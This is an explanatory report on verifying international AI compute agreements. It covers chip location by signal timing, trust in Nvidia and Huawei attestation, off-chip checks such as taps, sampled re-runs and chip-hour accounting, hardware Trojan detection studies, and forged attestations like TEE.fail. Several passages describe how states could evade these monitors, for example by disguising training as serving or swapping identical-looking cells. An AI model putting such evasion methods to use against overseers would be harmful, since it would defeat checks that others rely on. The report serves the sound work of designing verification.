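The signed report does not reveal where the chip is. To find out, a verifier can send the random number from a server at a known location and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, then:

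greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × 2 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 200 km of cable

The chip is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make a distant chip look close. However, the 200 km limit assumes that the signal travels through fibre. A state could build a chain of radio links, which carry signals at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, so the safe limit against a state would be 300 km.

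In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, explains how "landmark" servers could check the location of exported chips. Developers have demonstrated the method with Nvidia's H100. IAPS estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and that the necessary firmware update would cost under $1 million. These are supporters' estimates, and American semiconductor companies have argued that the technology needs a full feasibility review first.

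The CAIS Action Fund claims an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 km). This would be enough to tell a chip in Malaysia from one in mainland China, but not one in Hong Kong from one across the border in Shenzhen. Bill Foster, a physicist and member of the US Congress, wanted a much tighter limit. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), he proposed putting a trusted device inside each data centre. A reply within 10 microseconds would show that the chip was less than a mile away, since light can travel only 1.5 km each way in that time. At 10 microseconds per chip, checking 100,000 GPUs one after another would take one second. But the chip would also have to produce its signature within those 10 microseconds, which would probably be difficult for a small security processor.

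Foster thought a securely managed iPhone could serve as the trusted device. An iPhone might satisfy an American official enforcing export rules, but China would see a second American product in its data centre, and one with a satellite link. A verification body could instead use its own device or put landmark servers in neighbouring countries. Either way, it would control the clock and depend on Nvidia only for the chip's key.

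Scher and Thiergart identified that key as the main weakness. An owner who extracted it could load it into a cheap device beside the landmark server and ship the GPU abroad. The device would answer promptly with a valid signature. Location checks also need a network connection. The CAIS Action Fund points out that the American bill would allow in-person audits where there is no connection, so some of the most secretive data centres would still need inspectors.

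### American chips reporting on American laboratories

How far a state can trust these reports depends on which side made the chips and which side is being inspected. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the size of training runs, and American laboratories use Nvidia's attestation to prove that they comply. The United States is then both the supplier and the inspected state, and every entry in the table's second column belongs to a company under American law.

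If the US government wanted to hide a training run and could compel Nvidia to help, Nvidia could certify keys for GPUs that did not exist. Ordinary software could use those keys to impersonate GPUs and report permitted work, which would account for the computation that real GPUs had done for the secret run. Nvidia could also sign firmware that gave false measurements and publish matching reference values. The signatures would all be valid, so checking them would not reveal either deception.

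China could partly protect itself by buying GPUs of the same model elsewhere and taking them apart, although the ones in American laboratories might be different. Nvidia would also have a strong commercial reason to refuse, because foreign customers would abandon it if the fraud came out. But China could not tell whether Nvidia had refused, and a secret order might prevent the company from disclosing it. An attestation from an American chip would therefore be weak evidence for China unless inspectors or other instruments could confirm it.

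### American chips reporting on China

If the same chips are in Chinese data centres, the United States has more reason to trust them, since a company subject to US law made the keys and the firmware. Its main worry is that China has physical possession of the chips. Nvidia's security model does not cover an attacker who opens the chip's packaging to probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues noted that such an attack is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This may deter a thief with one GPU, but a state could afford to destroy hundreds while learning how to do it.

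Each GPU has its own key, so impersonating 1,000 of them would take 1,000 successful attacks. This is a useful barrier as long as each attack is expensive, but it would disappear if an attacker found a cheap method that works on every chip of a certain type. Researchers have already forged attestations.

China would worry about false accusations as well as spying. If anyone in the United States had kept a copy of a chip's device key, they could use it to sign a false report of a violation. Simmons had the same problem with his seismic stations.

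The attestation services also give Nvidia information about their users. Nvidia's terms for confidential computing allow it to collect the user's internet address and data that uniquely identify the GPU. If Chinese data centres used the services regularly, Nvidia could learn roughly how many chips each centre had. Storing the reference values and revocation data locally would reduce this exposure, but would not resolve the suspicions about hidden functions that Chinese regulators raised in their 2025 inquiry into Nvidia's H20 chip.

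An agreement that relied on American chips in both countries would therefore give the United States better evidence than China. Dividing control of the keys that sign certificates and reference values could make it fairer. Foster described a similar arrangement for a proposed system in which chips would need a licence to keep running. Six countries would each hold part of the licensing key, and any four could issue a licence together. The six were the United States and five of its allies, so a US-China agreement would have to give shares to China and probably to neutral countries. Even then, China would have to trust the keys that Nvidia had already put inside the chips.

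### When the inspected state makes its own chips

China may not rely on Nvidia for long. Transformer reported in 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei was still far behind its American competitors in quality and scale, but that China planned to triple its production of AI chips the following year.

If Chinese laboratories used Huawei's chips, China would have much less reason to fear spying through the hardware. But the United States would then face the same problem that China faces with American laboratories, because Huawei would control the device keys, firmware and certificates, and the Chinese government could order it to produce false reports. If each country used only its own chips, the arrangement would be equal, but neither side would have good evidence about the other.

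A mixture of chips from different manufacturers would be harder to monitor. Nvidia's system recognises only certificates that lead to Nvidia's root, so a Huawei chip would be missing from the results rather than marked as a failure. China could keep all its Nvidia GPUs within the agreed limits and do the prohibited training on Huawei's. A verification body would therefore need a root certificate, reference values and a firmware review from every manufacturer whose chips were powerful enough for such training. Common technical standards could let one verifier read reports from several companies, but would not make those reports more reliable.

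The verification body could still treat attestations from a state's own chips as a detailed declaration and check them against its own measurements, as the IAEA does with an operator's accounts.

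## Keep the checks off the rival's chips

Some researchers think the verification body should assume that a chip's reports may be false and check the chip's work from outside. In off-chip verification, inspectors and separate devices count the chips, record the traffic between machines, measure the machines' power use and repeat some of their work on other computers.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proposed combining such methods with evidence from the chips themselves and from the people who run them. Their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, drew on 18 expert interviews but had not yet been peer reviewed. It covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assumed more pessimistically that states will be able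 to train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so the verification body has to watch the small ones too.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues arranged the evidence in six layers, which depend on the maker of the AI chips to different degrees:

| Layer | Evidence | Dependence on the chip's maker |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | The chip's own signed records | Complete |
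| Off-chip network taps | Copies of data passing between machines | High for taps between individual chips, low for taps between servers |
| Off-chip analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar measurements | Limited, but the verification body needs to know the chip's true speed |
| Whistleblower programs | Deliberate reports by staff | None |
| Interviews of personnel | Slips and contradictions in what staff say | None |
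| National intelligence activities | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | None |

In principle, each layer could verify an agreement alone and a cheat would have to defeat all of them, but some layers share weak points. The taps and the sensors both need a trusted data centre to analyse what they record, so anyone who compromised it could defeat both. Whistleblower programs and interviews would both fail if the state confined the violation to a few loyal people.

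Any complete scheme has to establish that a state's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do no other work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues pointed out that a sensible cheat would attack the weakest of these checks. Monitoring declared data centres well would therefore achieve little if a state could build another in secret.

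### Counting the chips

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 12,800 AI chips and says that they only serve a finished model. They answer users' requests but train nothing new. (The figures in this example are invented.)

Inspectors would first check that the chips are there. Scher and Thiergart wanted them to compare the chips' unique identifiers with a register, install cameras to watch the chips, and monitor everything that enters or leaves the building. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar monitoring at the gates of missile factories.

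Hidden chips are harder to deal with. From a distance, a building full of AI chips looks much like any other data centre, so Scher and Thiergart preferred to track the chips from the factory. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. But millions of chips were already in use by 2024, and nobody had kept a central register. Inspectors would have to find as many as they could using sales records, declarations and intelligence.

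Counting the chips also doesn't show what they have been used for. Nuclear inspectors can tell from a sample how far uranium has been enriched, but computations leave no physical traces, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) noted in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. The verification body therefore has to collect its evidence while the chips are working.

### Limiting and recording the traffic

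Serving a model and training one produce very different traffic. Small groups of chips can each serve separate requests, but when training a large model, the groups usually process different data and repeatedly exchange gradients, the corrections each group calculates for the model's weights.

Scher and Thiergart suggested using this difference to make large training runs impractical. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups, or "pods", of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. The data centre in the example would have 100 pods. If the model has 70 billion weights and each gradient takes two bytes, a full exchange requires every pod to send about 140 gigabytes. With a limit of one megabyte per second:

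time for one exchange = 140,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second ≈ 39 hours

A thousand exchanges would take more than four years, and large training runs normally need many more exchanges than that. The same connection could carry about 250,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, which is plenty for answering questions in text.

This check doesn't require access to the state's code or cooperation from the maker of the AI chips. Inspectors would need to trust the network equipment and watch for extra cables. But the limit could be too tight for a model that handles images or video, and it would not stop anyone from training a small model inside one pod. Researchers are also developing ways to train with fewer exchanges, which would weaken the check.

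A network tap records traffic instead of limiting it. In the example, it could look for the large, regular exchanges typical of training. Baker and colleagues hoped to use taps to confirm exactly which program the chips had run. The taps would also record kernels, the small programs that tell a chip what to calculate. Analysts would re-run some of these kernels to check that the chip's instructions do what its maker claims. They would then compare the recorded traffic with what the declared program should have produced, which Baker and colleagues described as an unsolved problem.

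The amount of data is another obstacle. A tap between servers might receive 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample. Taps between chips would expose more of the work but would have to handle terabytes per second. They would also have to fit into proprietary connections, or between a processor and memory that share a package. This would probably require the chipmaker's help, which off-chip verification is meant to avoid.

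The chips' own security can also interfere with monitoring. If Nvidia's confidential computing encrypts the traffic, a tap records only scrambled data. The state would then have to release the keys to equipment under its supervision or turn the encryption off during normal work.

### Re-running a sample

A tap between servers could show that the pods were not training together, but not which model they were serving. The verification body can check the model by repeating some of the work.

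The state would log each batch of requests along with the answers, the version of the model and any random numbers the program used. It would send the verification body a hash of each log, which would keep the contents secret but expose any later change to them. The verification body would pick some hashes at random, and the state would take the matching logs and the model to a trusted data centre. Computers there would rerun the requests and compare the answers with those in the logs.

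A fairly small sample can expose widespread cheating. If 1% of the logs are false, re-running 500 of them has a 99% chance of including at least one false log. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 39%, but the state would have freed only about 300 of the cluster's 307,200 chip-hours per day.

Repeating an honest computation does not always give the same result. GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding errors can change the result. Some models also process a request differently depending on what else is in the batch. Baker and colleagues thought operators could remove these differences when serving a model by recording the random numbers, repeating whole batches and calculating with whole numbers, which avoids most rounding.

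Training is harder to reproduce exactly. If the state declared a training run, it would save copies of the model along the way, and the verification body would repeat the training between two consecutive copies. The verification body would then have to decide how much its result could differ from the later copy.

A matching answer does not prove that the cluster did all the work in the log. The state could list the same requests many times but process them only once, or design a model whose answers a much smaller program could predict. Baker and colleagues suggested searching the logs for duplicates and making the state reproduce the model's intermediate calculations as well as its answers. They acknowledged that nobody had shown such checks to be sufficient against new forms of cheating.

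### Accounting for the remaining time

Even if every log is true, the cluster may have done other work that the state did not log. The verification body therefore has to estimate how much chip time the declared work needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × share of the maximum achieved)

Suppose each chip can do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour, and the state declares 4 × 10²³ operations in a day. If the chips can run at 40% of their maximum speed on this kind of work, the declared operations would take about 278,000 chip-hours and leave 29,000 unexplained. At 50%, they would take only 222,000 and leave 85,000 unexplained. Over 100 days, the unexplained total would be 2.9 million chip-hours at 40% and 8.5 million at 50%.

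The verification body has to assume that the state's engineers are good, or a state with better software than it admits could hide a lot of work. But this assumption would make an honest operator with mediocre engineers look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggested helping such operators improve their software, although this would mean giving technology to a rival.

The figure for the chips' maximum speed also comes from the manufacturer. A company working with the inspected state could publish too low a figure, which would make the declared work seem to take up more of the chips' time than it did. The verification body could test the chips against others it knows well, or examine their circuits.

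Power meters provide a separate check, because unlogged work uses electricity. However, a chip's power use depends on its temperature, its clock speed and the type of calculation, so a meter reading alone does not give a count of operations. A state could also disguise training as serving. Scher and Thiergart thought that slowing training by 20% might be enough, and a government could easily accept that slowdown.

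One proposal for making secret training harder to hide is to record a baseline. An inspector would review the code while the cluster served its usual model, and record the cluster's power use and traffic. Until the operator made a major software change, inspectors would only need to compare new readings with this baseline. To escape notice, the state would have to make secret training resemble the cluster's normal pattern. The inspector would still need to be sure that the code on the screen was the code running on the chips.

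### What a mismatch would mean

Each check relies on different equipment, and a discrepancy means something different in each case. The last column gives the development times that Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024:

| Check | What a discrepancy might mean | What the verification body has to trust | Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Someone has moved or swapped chips | Cameras, seals and chip identifiers | Under 1 year |
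| Limiting traffic between pods | Someone has added a cable or changed the network | Network equipment and cameras | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power and traffic with a baseline | The cluster is doing different work | Meters, and the code review behind the baseline | Under 2 years |
| Re-running logged work | The log is false, or the re-run has gone wrong | Every important part of the trusted data centre | 1–5 years |
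| Accounting for chip time | The cluster has done unlogged work, or is inefficient | The other checks and the figure for the chip's speed | Under 1 year |

Suppose three of the 500 re-run batches give different answers. The cause could be a rounding difference that nobody removed, or an error in the log. The state might have served a smaller model than it declared and used the time it saved for something else. Or somebody may have tampered with the trusted data centre to create a false accusation.

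The verification body would probably first repeat the re-run on different machines. If the answers still differed, it could ask the state to explain, investigate more closely or demand that the cluster pause. Three failed batches in 500 would be weak evidence of a large secret training run, because they represent about 0.6% of the declared work, or less than 2,000 chip-hours per day. If 100 batches in 500 failed, a fifth of the declared time would be in doubt, and an innocent explanation would be much harder to believe.

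### A data centre that both sides trust

Re-running the work in another building moves the supplier problem to the computers there. Their processors, memory, network chips and software come from different companies, and both sides have to trust or examine all of them. Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and thought it might require new AI hardware or very strict security.

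Baker and colleagues proposed dividing control of the site between the verification body and the inspected state. The verification body would supply and operate the computers so that the state could not falsify the result. The state would guard the outside of the building, block radio signals, search people as they left and limit what information came out, perhaps to a simple pass or fail. The state would need these controls because the building would contain its model weights and its users' requests. Scher and Thiergart compared the sensitivity of such information to that of nuclear weapon locations.

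Choosing the processor is the hardest part. The easiest way to reproduce work from Nvidia chips is to use more Nvidia chips, but this would bring back China's worries about hidden circuitry. A rigged data centre could report a false match to hide an American violation, or a false mismatch to frame China.

The two sides could instead convert the program to run on processors from another supplier. This takes work and may introduce new rounding differences, and the other supplier is also subject to some government. Ordinary processors from a trusted source could imitate the AI chips, but one expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times, so this would be practical only for tiny samples.

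Still, it is easier to secure one small data centre than every data centre in a country. If the verification body re-ran one batch in a thousand, 128 trusted chips could check a sample of the work done by 128,000 others. Specialists could examine those 128 chips closely, and the verification body could keep them offline and under guard. If the chips reported on themselves instead, the verification body would have to trust all 128,000 while they were in the inspected state's buildings.

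### Asking the people who work there

Large AI projects employ many people who might notice a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A state that secretly trained a model in the example data centre would probably also need technicians to change the network and engineers to falsify the logs.

Baker and colleagues wanted the state to send relevant staff on regular visits to an office secured by the verification body. All visits would be the same length, so that an employer could not identify a whistleblower by how long the conversation took. Staff could look at the declarations about their own work and say whether they were true. Someone who knew of no violation might still notice that a declaration gave the wrong model or left out a project. The two sides would agree on the questions in advance to protect commercial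 and state secrets.

These programs need no new hardware, and they could reveal tampering at a chip factory as well as in a data centre. It is unclear how well they would work against a determined government, which could limit the secret to a small, closely watched group or threaten people's families. AI systems are also taking over more engineering work, which reduces the number of people who need to know about the tampering.

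Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the inspected state's cooperation, but other countries may have no way to check the agencies' findings. That would bring back the dependence on a few governments that the IAEA tried to reduce by buying satellite images.

### More access, more people and more devices

Supporters of off-chip verification disagree more about timing than about methods. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would need specialised verification hardware in data centres and one mutually verified data centre for the analysis. Scher and Thiergart thought that states could verify many agreements even at short notice if they allowed enough physical access, although most of the technical methods needed years of research. Baker and colleagues gave no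 date, but expected that a capable state could evade both on-chip and off-chip checks until research had advanced considerably.

None of the three groups put a total price on off-chip verification. Precise measurements might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per rack would be cheaper but would leave more room for unlogged work. Baker and colleagues roughly estimate that storing the logs would add only about 0.01% to the cost of serving a model. Relying on the security built into existing chips could also be expensive. If it proved inadequate, replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

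The main advantage of outside devices is that states could add them to chips they already own and choose simple designs from suppliers they trust. A power meter is much easier to examine than a GPU. But someone still has to make the meters and taps, and a tap on a laboratory's internal network would be a good place to hide a spying device. Baker and colleagues therefore wanted open designs and random sampling, as in the plans for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, and wanted the devices kept off the internet.

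Off-chip verification also requires the inspected state to accept much more intrusion than a signed message from a chip would. Inspectors would enter its data centres, review code and speak to its staff, and the state would have to send its most valuable models to a facility where the computers belong to someone else.

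## Can examination find a flaw that the maker put in?

Seals do not protect against a flaw that the maker built in before the inspectors approved the instrument. In a chip, that flaw could be a hardware Trojan, a hidden change made to the circuitry during design or manufacture. It could, for example, leak data or shut the chip down on command.

Much of the argument over AI chips depends on whether examiners can find flaws that the maker put in. If they can, enough inspection could justify trusting even a rival's chips.

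### Forty changes on four chips

In the 2023 experiment *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four real chips with their design files. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing, with feature sizes, from oldest to newest, of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

The researchers split into two teams. The red team emulated a Trojan by creating ten differences, at random positions, between each chip and its design file. Each difference affected one cell, a small standard block of circuitry such as a logic gate. Some cells were functional where the file showed filler, and others were a different type from the one in the file. The four chips had about 3.4 million cells in total, so the 40 changes affected roughly 0.001% of them.

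To find the changes, the blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layer was visible, then photographed that layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software matched the images to the design file and cut out a picture of every cell. Where the file showed filler, the software looked for vias, the tiny vertical connections that working cells need. Elsewhere, it compared each cell with a reference picture of that cell type and flagged any that looked different.

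| Feature size | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, which also produced most of the false alarms. Some false alarms came from dust and debris. A person could check 360 suspicious pictures fairly quickly. Puschner and colleagues concluded that the method is highly accurate if the images are good enough, and that it scales to large chips.

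An AI processor would stretch that claim. The area examined on the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimetre, while Nvidia's H100 covers about 814. At the same pace, photographing one layer of one H100 with one microscope would take:

36 hours × 814 ÷ 0.962 ≈ 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years

A hundred microscopes could finish in about two weeks. But the H100's features are much smaller than 28 nm, so the work would probably go more slowly.

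### Different cells that look the same

The 2023 experiment did not show whether the blue team missed three changes because its images were poor or because the cells actually looked alike. Better microscopes would solve only the first problem. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same images to find out which explanation was correct.

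They combined 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove dust and noise, and recorded where the cell's vias were. They compared every pair of cells that had the same width but did different things. The similarity score is the share of the two cells' vias that line up. If the two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 line up, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips (90 nm, 65 nm and 40 nm) and 0.5 on the 28 nm chip. Five pairs of cells scored 1 on the 28 nm chip, as did one pair on the 90 nm chip and one on the 40 nm chip. The closest pair on the 65 nm chip scored 0.97. In most of the closest pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other, as when a buffer passes on a signal and an inverter flips it.

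The new method found all 40 of the original changes, including the three that the blue team had missed. But the red team had chosen its replacements at random. An attacker who knew the cells would choose from the identical pairs, and the method would find nothing.

To show what such an attacker could do, Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of a small open-source processor. In the 28 nm version, swapping just two cells made the processor run every program with the highest privileges. They did not manufacture the altered processor, and noted that the change would be noticed once a program used privileges it should not have had. A Trojan that waited for a secret trigger would be harder to notice but would need many more altered cells.

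Designers can remedy this by avoiding cells that look alike. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine cell types from their 28 nm design, the chip's area grew by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. They also wanted manufacturers to adopt a design rule that no two cell types may share a pattern of vias.

Dorschel and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as features shrink further. They based this prediction on four chips, only one of which had 28 nm features, but it is worrying for AI processors, which are made with much newer processes. Some more expensive imaging techniques can show differences in the silicon's chemical treatment that don't appear in ordinary images, but using them across a whole chip would be slow and costly.

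The study also considered only swaps between standard cells, which one employee with access to the files could make. A wholly malicious factory could alter individual transistors without changing the visible layout. Dorschel and colleagues thought no practical defence was possible against an attacker with no limits.

### A faithful copy of a dishonest design

Both experiments assumed that the design file could be trusted. Examiners who compare a chip with its file learn whether the factory followed the file. If the designer put a hidden function in the file, an honest factory will reproduce it, and the chip will match.

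This matters for AI chips because different companies usually design and manufacture them. Nvidia designs its processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. A comparison could help Nvidia check TSMC's work. It would help China much less, because China mainly suspects Nvidia, which would be supplying the file.

Examiners could look for Trojans in the design itself. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) argued that careful analysis of the design data can reveal them. This is plausible for a small circuit with a clear purpose, but much less so for a processor with tens of billions of transistors, where examiners would also need to know what each part was supposed to do.

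A deliberate flaw may also look like an ordinary mistake. Baker and colleagues cited Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. These were presumably honest errors, yet paid reviewers missed them. A designer who wanted secret access could leave a similar error and, if anyone found it, call it a mistake and fix it.

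### What the makers would have to hand over

Baker and colleagues considered the case in which the designer, the manufacturer and the chips' owner may all be helping a government deceive the verification body. Several computer security experts they interviewed said this differed from the threats they normally plan for, because at least one of those parties is usually on the customer's side.

The appendix to their paper sets out four steps for everything the verification body relies on, from its own software down to the circuitry. The makers disclose the design. Examiners confirm that the real product matches it, then search it for weaknesses. Finally, somebody fixes the weaknesses or finds a way to do without the faulty part.

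Companies are likely to resist disclosing their chip designs, which are among their most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggested that companies could publish the relevant parts or show them to examiners under technical protections that keep them confidential. They added that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading designs, so disclosure might do less harm than it seems, though this may not reassure a company that is about to release a new product.

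Examiners would need to make two comparisons to confirm that the hardware matches the design. They would take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer and check each layer against the layout, the detailed map of shapes that the factory prints. They would also check that the layout matches the circuit the designer says it represents. They could try rerunning the design software for this second check, but processing one design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software does not always produce the same layout twice.

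Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues proposed examining different layers on different copies of the chip at the same time. Examiners could also limit the work to the part that handles security. Photographing one layer of a one-square-millimetre security block would take about a day and a half at the pace of the 28 nm experiment. But the examiners would then have to establish that this block really controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy.

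Software raises similar problems. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Baker and colleagues thought a verification system could depend mainly on a hypervisor, a much smaller program that separates the virtual computers on one machine. Some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines. One expert they interviewed was confident that, after extensive auditing, such a program could be suitable even when the stakes are high.

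Firmware is harder to check because it helps to measure itself, so malicious firmware could report that it is harmless. Examiners might have to take apart the memory that stores it and read the contents directly. The two sides would also need reference values that did not come from the designer. Baker and colleagues suggested that the two sides could produce these values together by simulating a correct start-up on equipment they both trusted. The designer would also have to give up its usual power to approve new firmware, perhaps by revoking its signing key and replacing it with one held by the verification body.

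All this would be slow and expensive, and Baker and colleagues rated every method of confirming the hardware's authenticity as technically challenging or ambitious. They thought the full set of measures was most necessary when an untrusted supplier makes the chips and the inspected state runs them. A verification body that relies on the chips' own reports is in this position, but one that buys its own measuring devices can compare results from different suppliers' devices.

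### How many chips to destroy

Taking a chip apart destroys it, so examiners can test only a sample. A malicious factory could exploit this by altering only some of the chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* describes how a factory might make a second set of masks, the stencils used to print circuits, and use it for only a small part of a batch. A second set is expensive, but a government might be willing to pay for it.

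If a fraction f of the chips are altered and examiners pick n at random, then:

chance of picking at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose examiners take 300 chips from a delivery of 100,000. If 1% of the delivery is altered, their chance of picking at least one altered chip is 95%. If only 0.1% is altered, that chance falls to 26%, and they would have to destroy about 3,000 chips to get back to 95%. At $30,000 per chip, the bill would rise from $9 million to $90 million, not counting the cost of examining them.

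These figures assume that examiners recognise every altered chip they pick. In the 28 nm experiment, the blue team found seven of the ten changes. If examiners had a 70% chance of recognising each altered chip, the chance of success with 300 chips and 1% altered would be:

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.7)³⁰⁰ ≈ 88%

This is still quite good, but it assumes that each failure is independent. If the examiners' method cannot detect a change in one chip because of the identical cells that Dorschel and colleagues found, it cannot detect the same change in any other chip, so they could destroy all 3,000 and find nothing.

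A larger sample also does little to catch a dishonest designer. The designer's flaw will normally be in every chip, including the first one the examiners open, but they still have to recognise it.

The examiners must also select the samples themselves, from chips already delivered or in use. A supplier that knows which chips will go to the laboratory can make sure that those are clean.

### False reports from genuine chips

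A chip can match an honest design and still produce false reports if its owner can exploit a weakness in that design. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on current server hardware that let them forge a server's attestations if they had physical access to it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an online research forum, describes a forged report that contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust.

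The attack affected recent Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek quoted the researchers as saying that it also broke the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on a protected environment on the main processor. An attacker could therefore send a verifier a convincing but false report about a GPU without tampering with the GPU itself.

Another group, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, has since disclosed a successor attack called DDRop. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reported that it allowed forged attestations on Intel's technology and had a more limited effect on AMD's. The weakness is in the hardware, so a simple software patch cannot remove it.

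The makers did not dispute the findings. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated its position that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its product's protections. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. However, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD announced updates for another weakness that required physical access, although it considered that one out of scope too.

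In ordinary cloud computing, the makers' position is reasonable. A customer who rents a server mainly wants protection from the cloud company's software and from its other customers. The cloud company locks the building and watches its technicians, and it would lose business if customers learned that it had tampered with their servers.

Under an AI agreement, the inspected state would own the building, employ the guards, and have a reason to falsify the reports. It could also spend years working on the servers. The chipmakers exclude this situation, which the IAEA plans for.

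Some chips are due to get better physical protection. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a layer of sensors on the back of the chip that detects physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if anyone removes the layer. AMD intends these chips for uses such as defence systems and data centre networking, and they are not the processors that train large AI models. The first samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD cautions that the chips will not be tamper-proof.

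Until AI processors have something similar, a verification body that relied on attestation would need to put physical safeguards around the servers. Baker and colleagues suggested tamper-evident cameras. Inspectors could also use sealed enclosures, as they do with shared instruments in nuclear plants. Either measure would bring inspectors back into the data centre, which remote attestation was meant to avoid.

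### What the IAEA's reviews can find

The IAEA faces the same question about devices it did not design. In a vulnerability assessment, reviewers can find an unprotected signal or a weak password, and they may find a deliberate flaw if it leaves a trace in the device's design or behaviour.

Haddal and colleagues studied each stage in the life of safeguards equipment and found opportunities for tampering long before the review. Someone could add an unnecessary feature, such as a wireless connection, to the requirements. Designers often start from an earlier product and add commercial parts, and manufacturers may outsource some of the work. Someone could insert a compromised part at any of these suppliers.

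Haddal and colleagues wanted designers to list what a device must not be able to do as well as what it should do. Switching off an unwanted function in software is a weak safeguard, because someone may be able to switch it back on without the user knowing.

The small market for safeguards equipment makes the problem worse. The maker of a specialised safeguards instrument can tell that it is going to the IAEA, whereas a company that makes ordinary cameras does not know who will buy each one. The instrument maker could therefore put a flaw in only the IAEA's units. The Agency also has too few devices to spare the number needed for a large enough sample. Destroying 300 video cameras would have removed more than a quarter of those it had in place in 2009.

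Later testing may not help much either. Haddal and colleagues warned that testers might not look for malicious additions during the Agency's 90-day trial of unattended systems at its headquarters. A device with a hidden trigger could work perfectly throughout the trial, and passing would make its users more confident in it.

Someone could alter a device when it goes back to the vendor for repair. Haddal and colleagues recommended inspecting devices for counterfeit parts and for anything not in the design. They also wanted the IAEA to check its software against a hash that it obtained separately. These were general precautions. They did not examine particular IAEA instruments for flaws, and they acknowledged that they knew little about how the agency's suppliers make and ship their products.

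If assessors find a weakness, the Agency can have it fixed or reject the device. If they find none, the Agency knows only that one team, with limited time, found no weakness in the units and documents it received. That finding is more convincing if the team's government would have been glad to expose a flaw in the developer's work. The procedure that Haddal and colleagues describe requires a different state's programme to do the assessment, but the two states may be close allies.

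## Can the supplier's government cut off or redirect the service?

Even if a satellite or chip passes every examination, the company behind it may stop supplying data to the verification body or start supplying them to somebody else. In 2026 the US government asked satellite companies to withhold images of the Middle East while the IAEA was using satellites to watch Iranian nuclear sites that it could not enter. Later that year, Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to run software that helps US officials check where its chips are.

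### How images of Iran disappeared from the market

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first days of the war, reporters used commercial satellite images, many of them from Planet, to document damage that governments had not confirmed. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, gives the example of a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people. The images helped show that the strike was probably American.

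On 6 March Planet began delaying new satellite images of the Gulf states and Iraq by four days. On 11 March it lengthened the delay to two weeks and expanded the area to include all of Iran. The company wanted to prevent Iran from using its images to target American and allied forces. A spokesperson said no government had required the change, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

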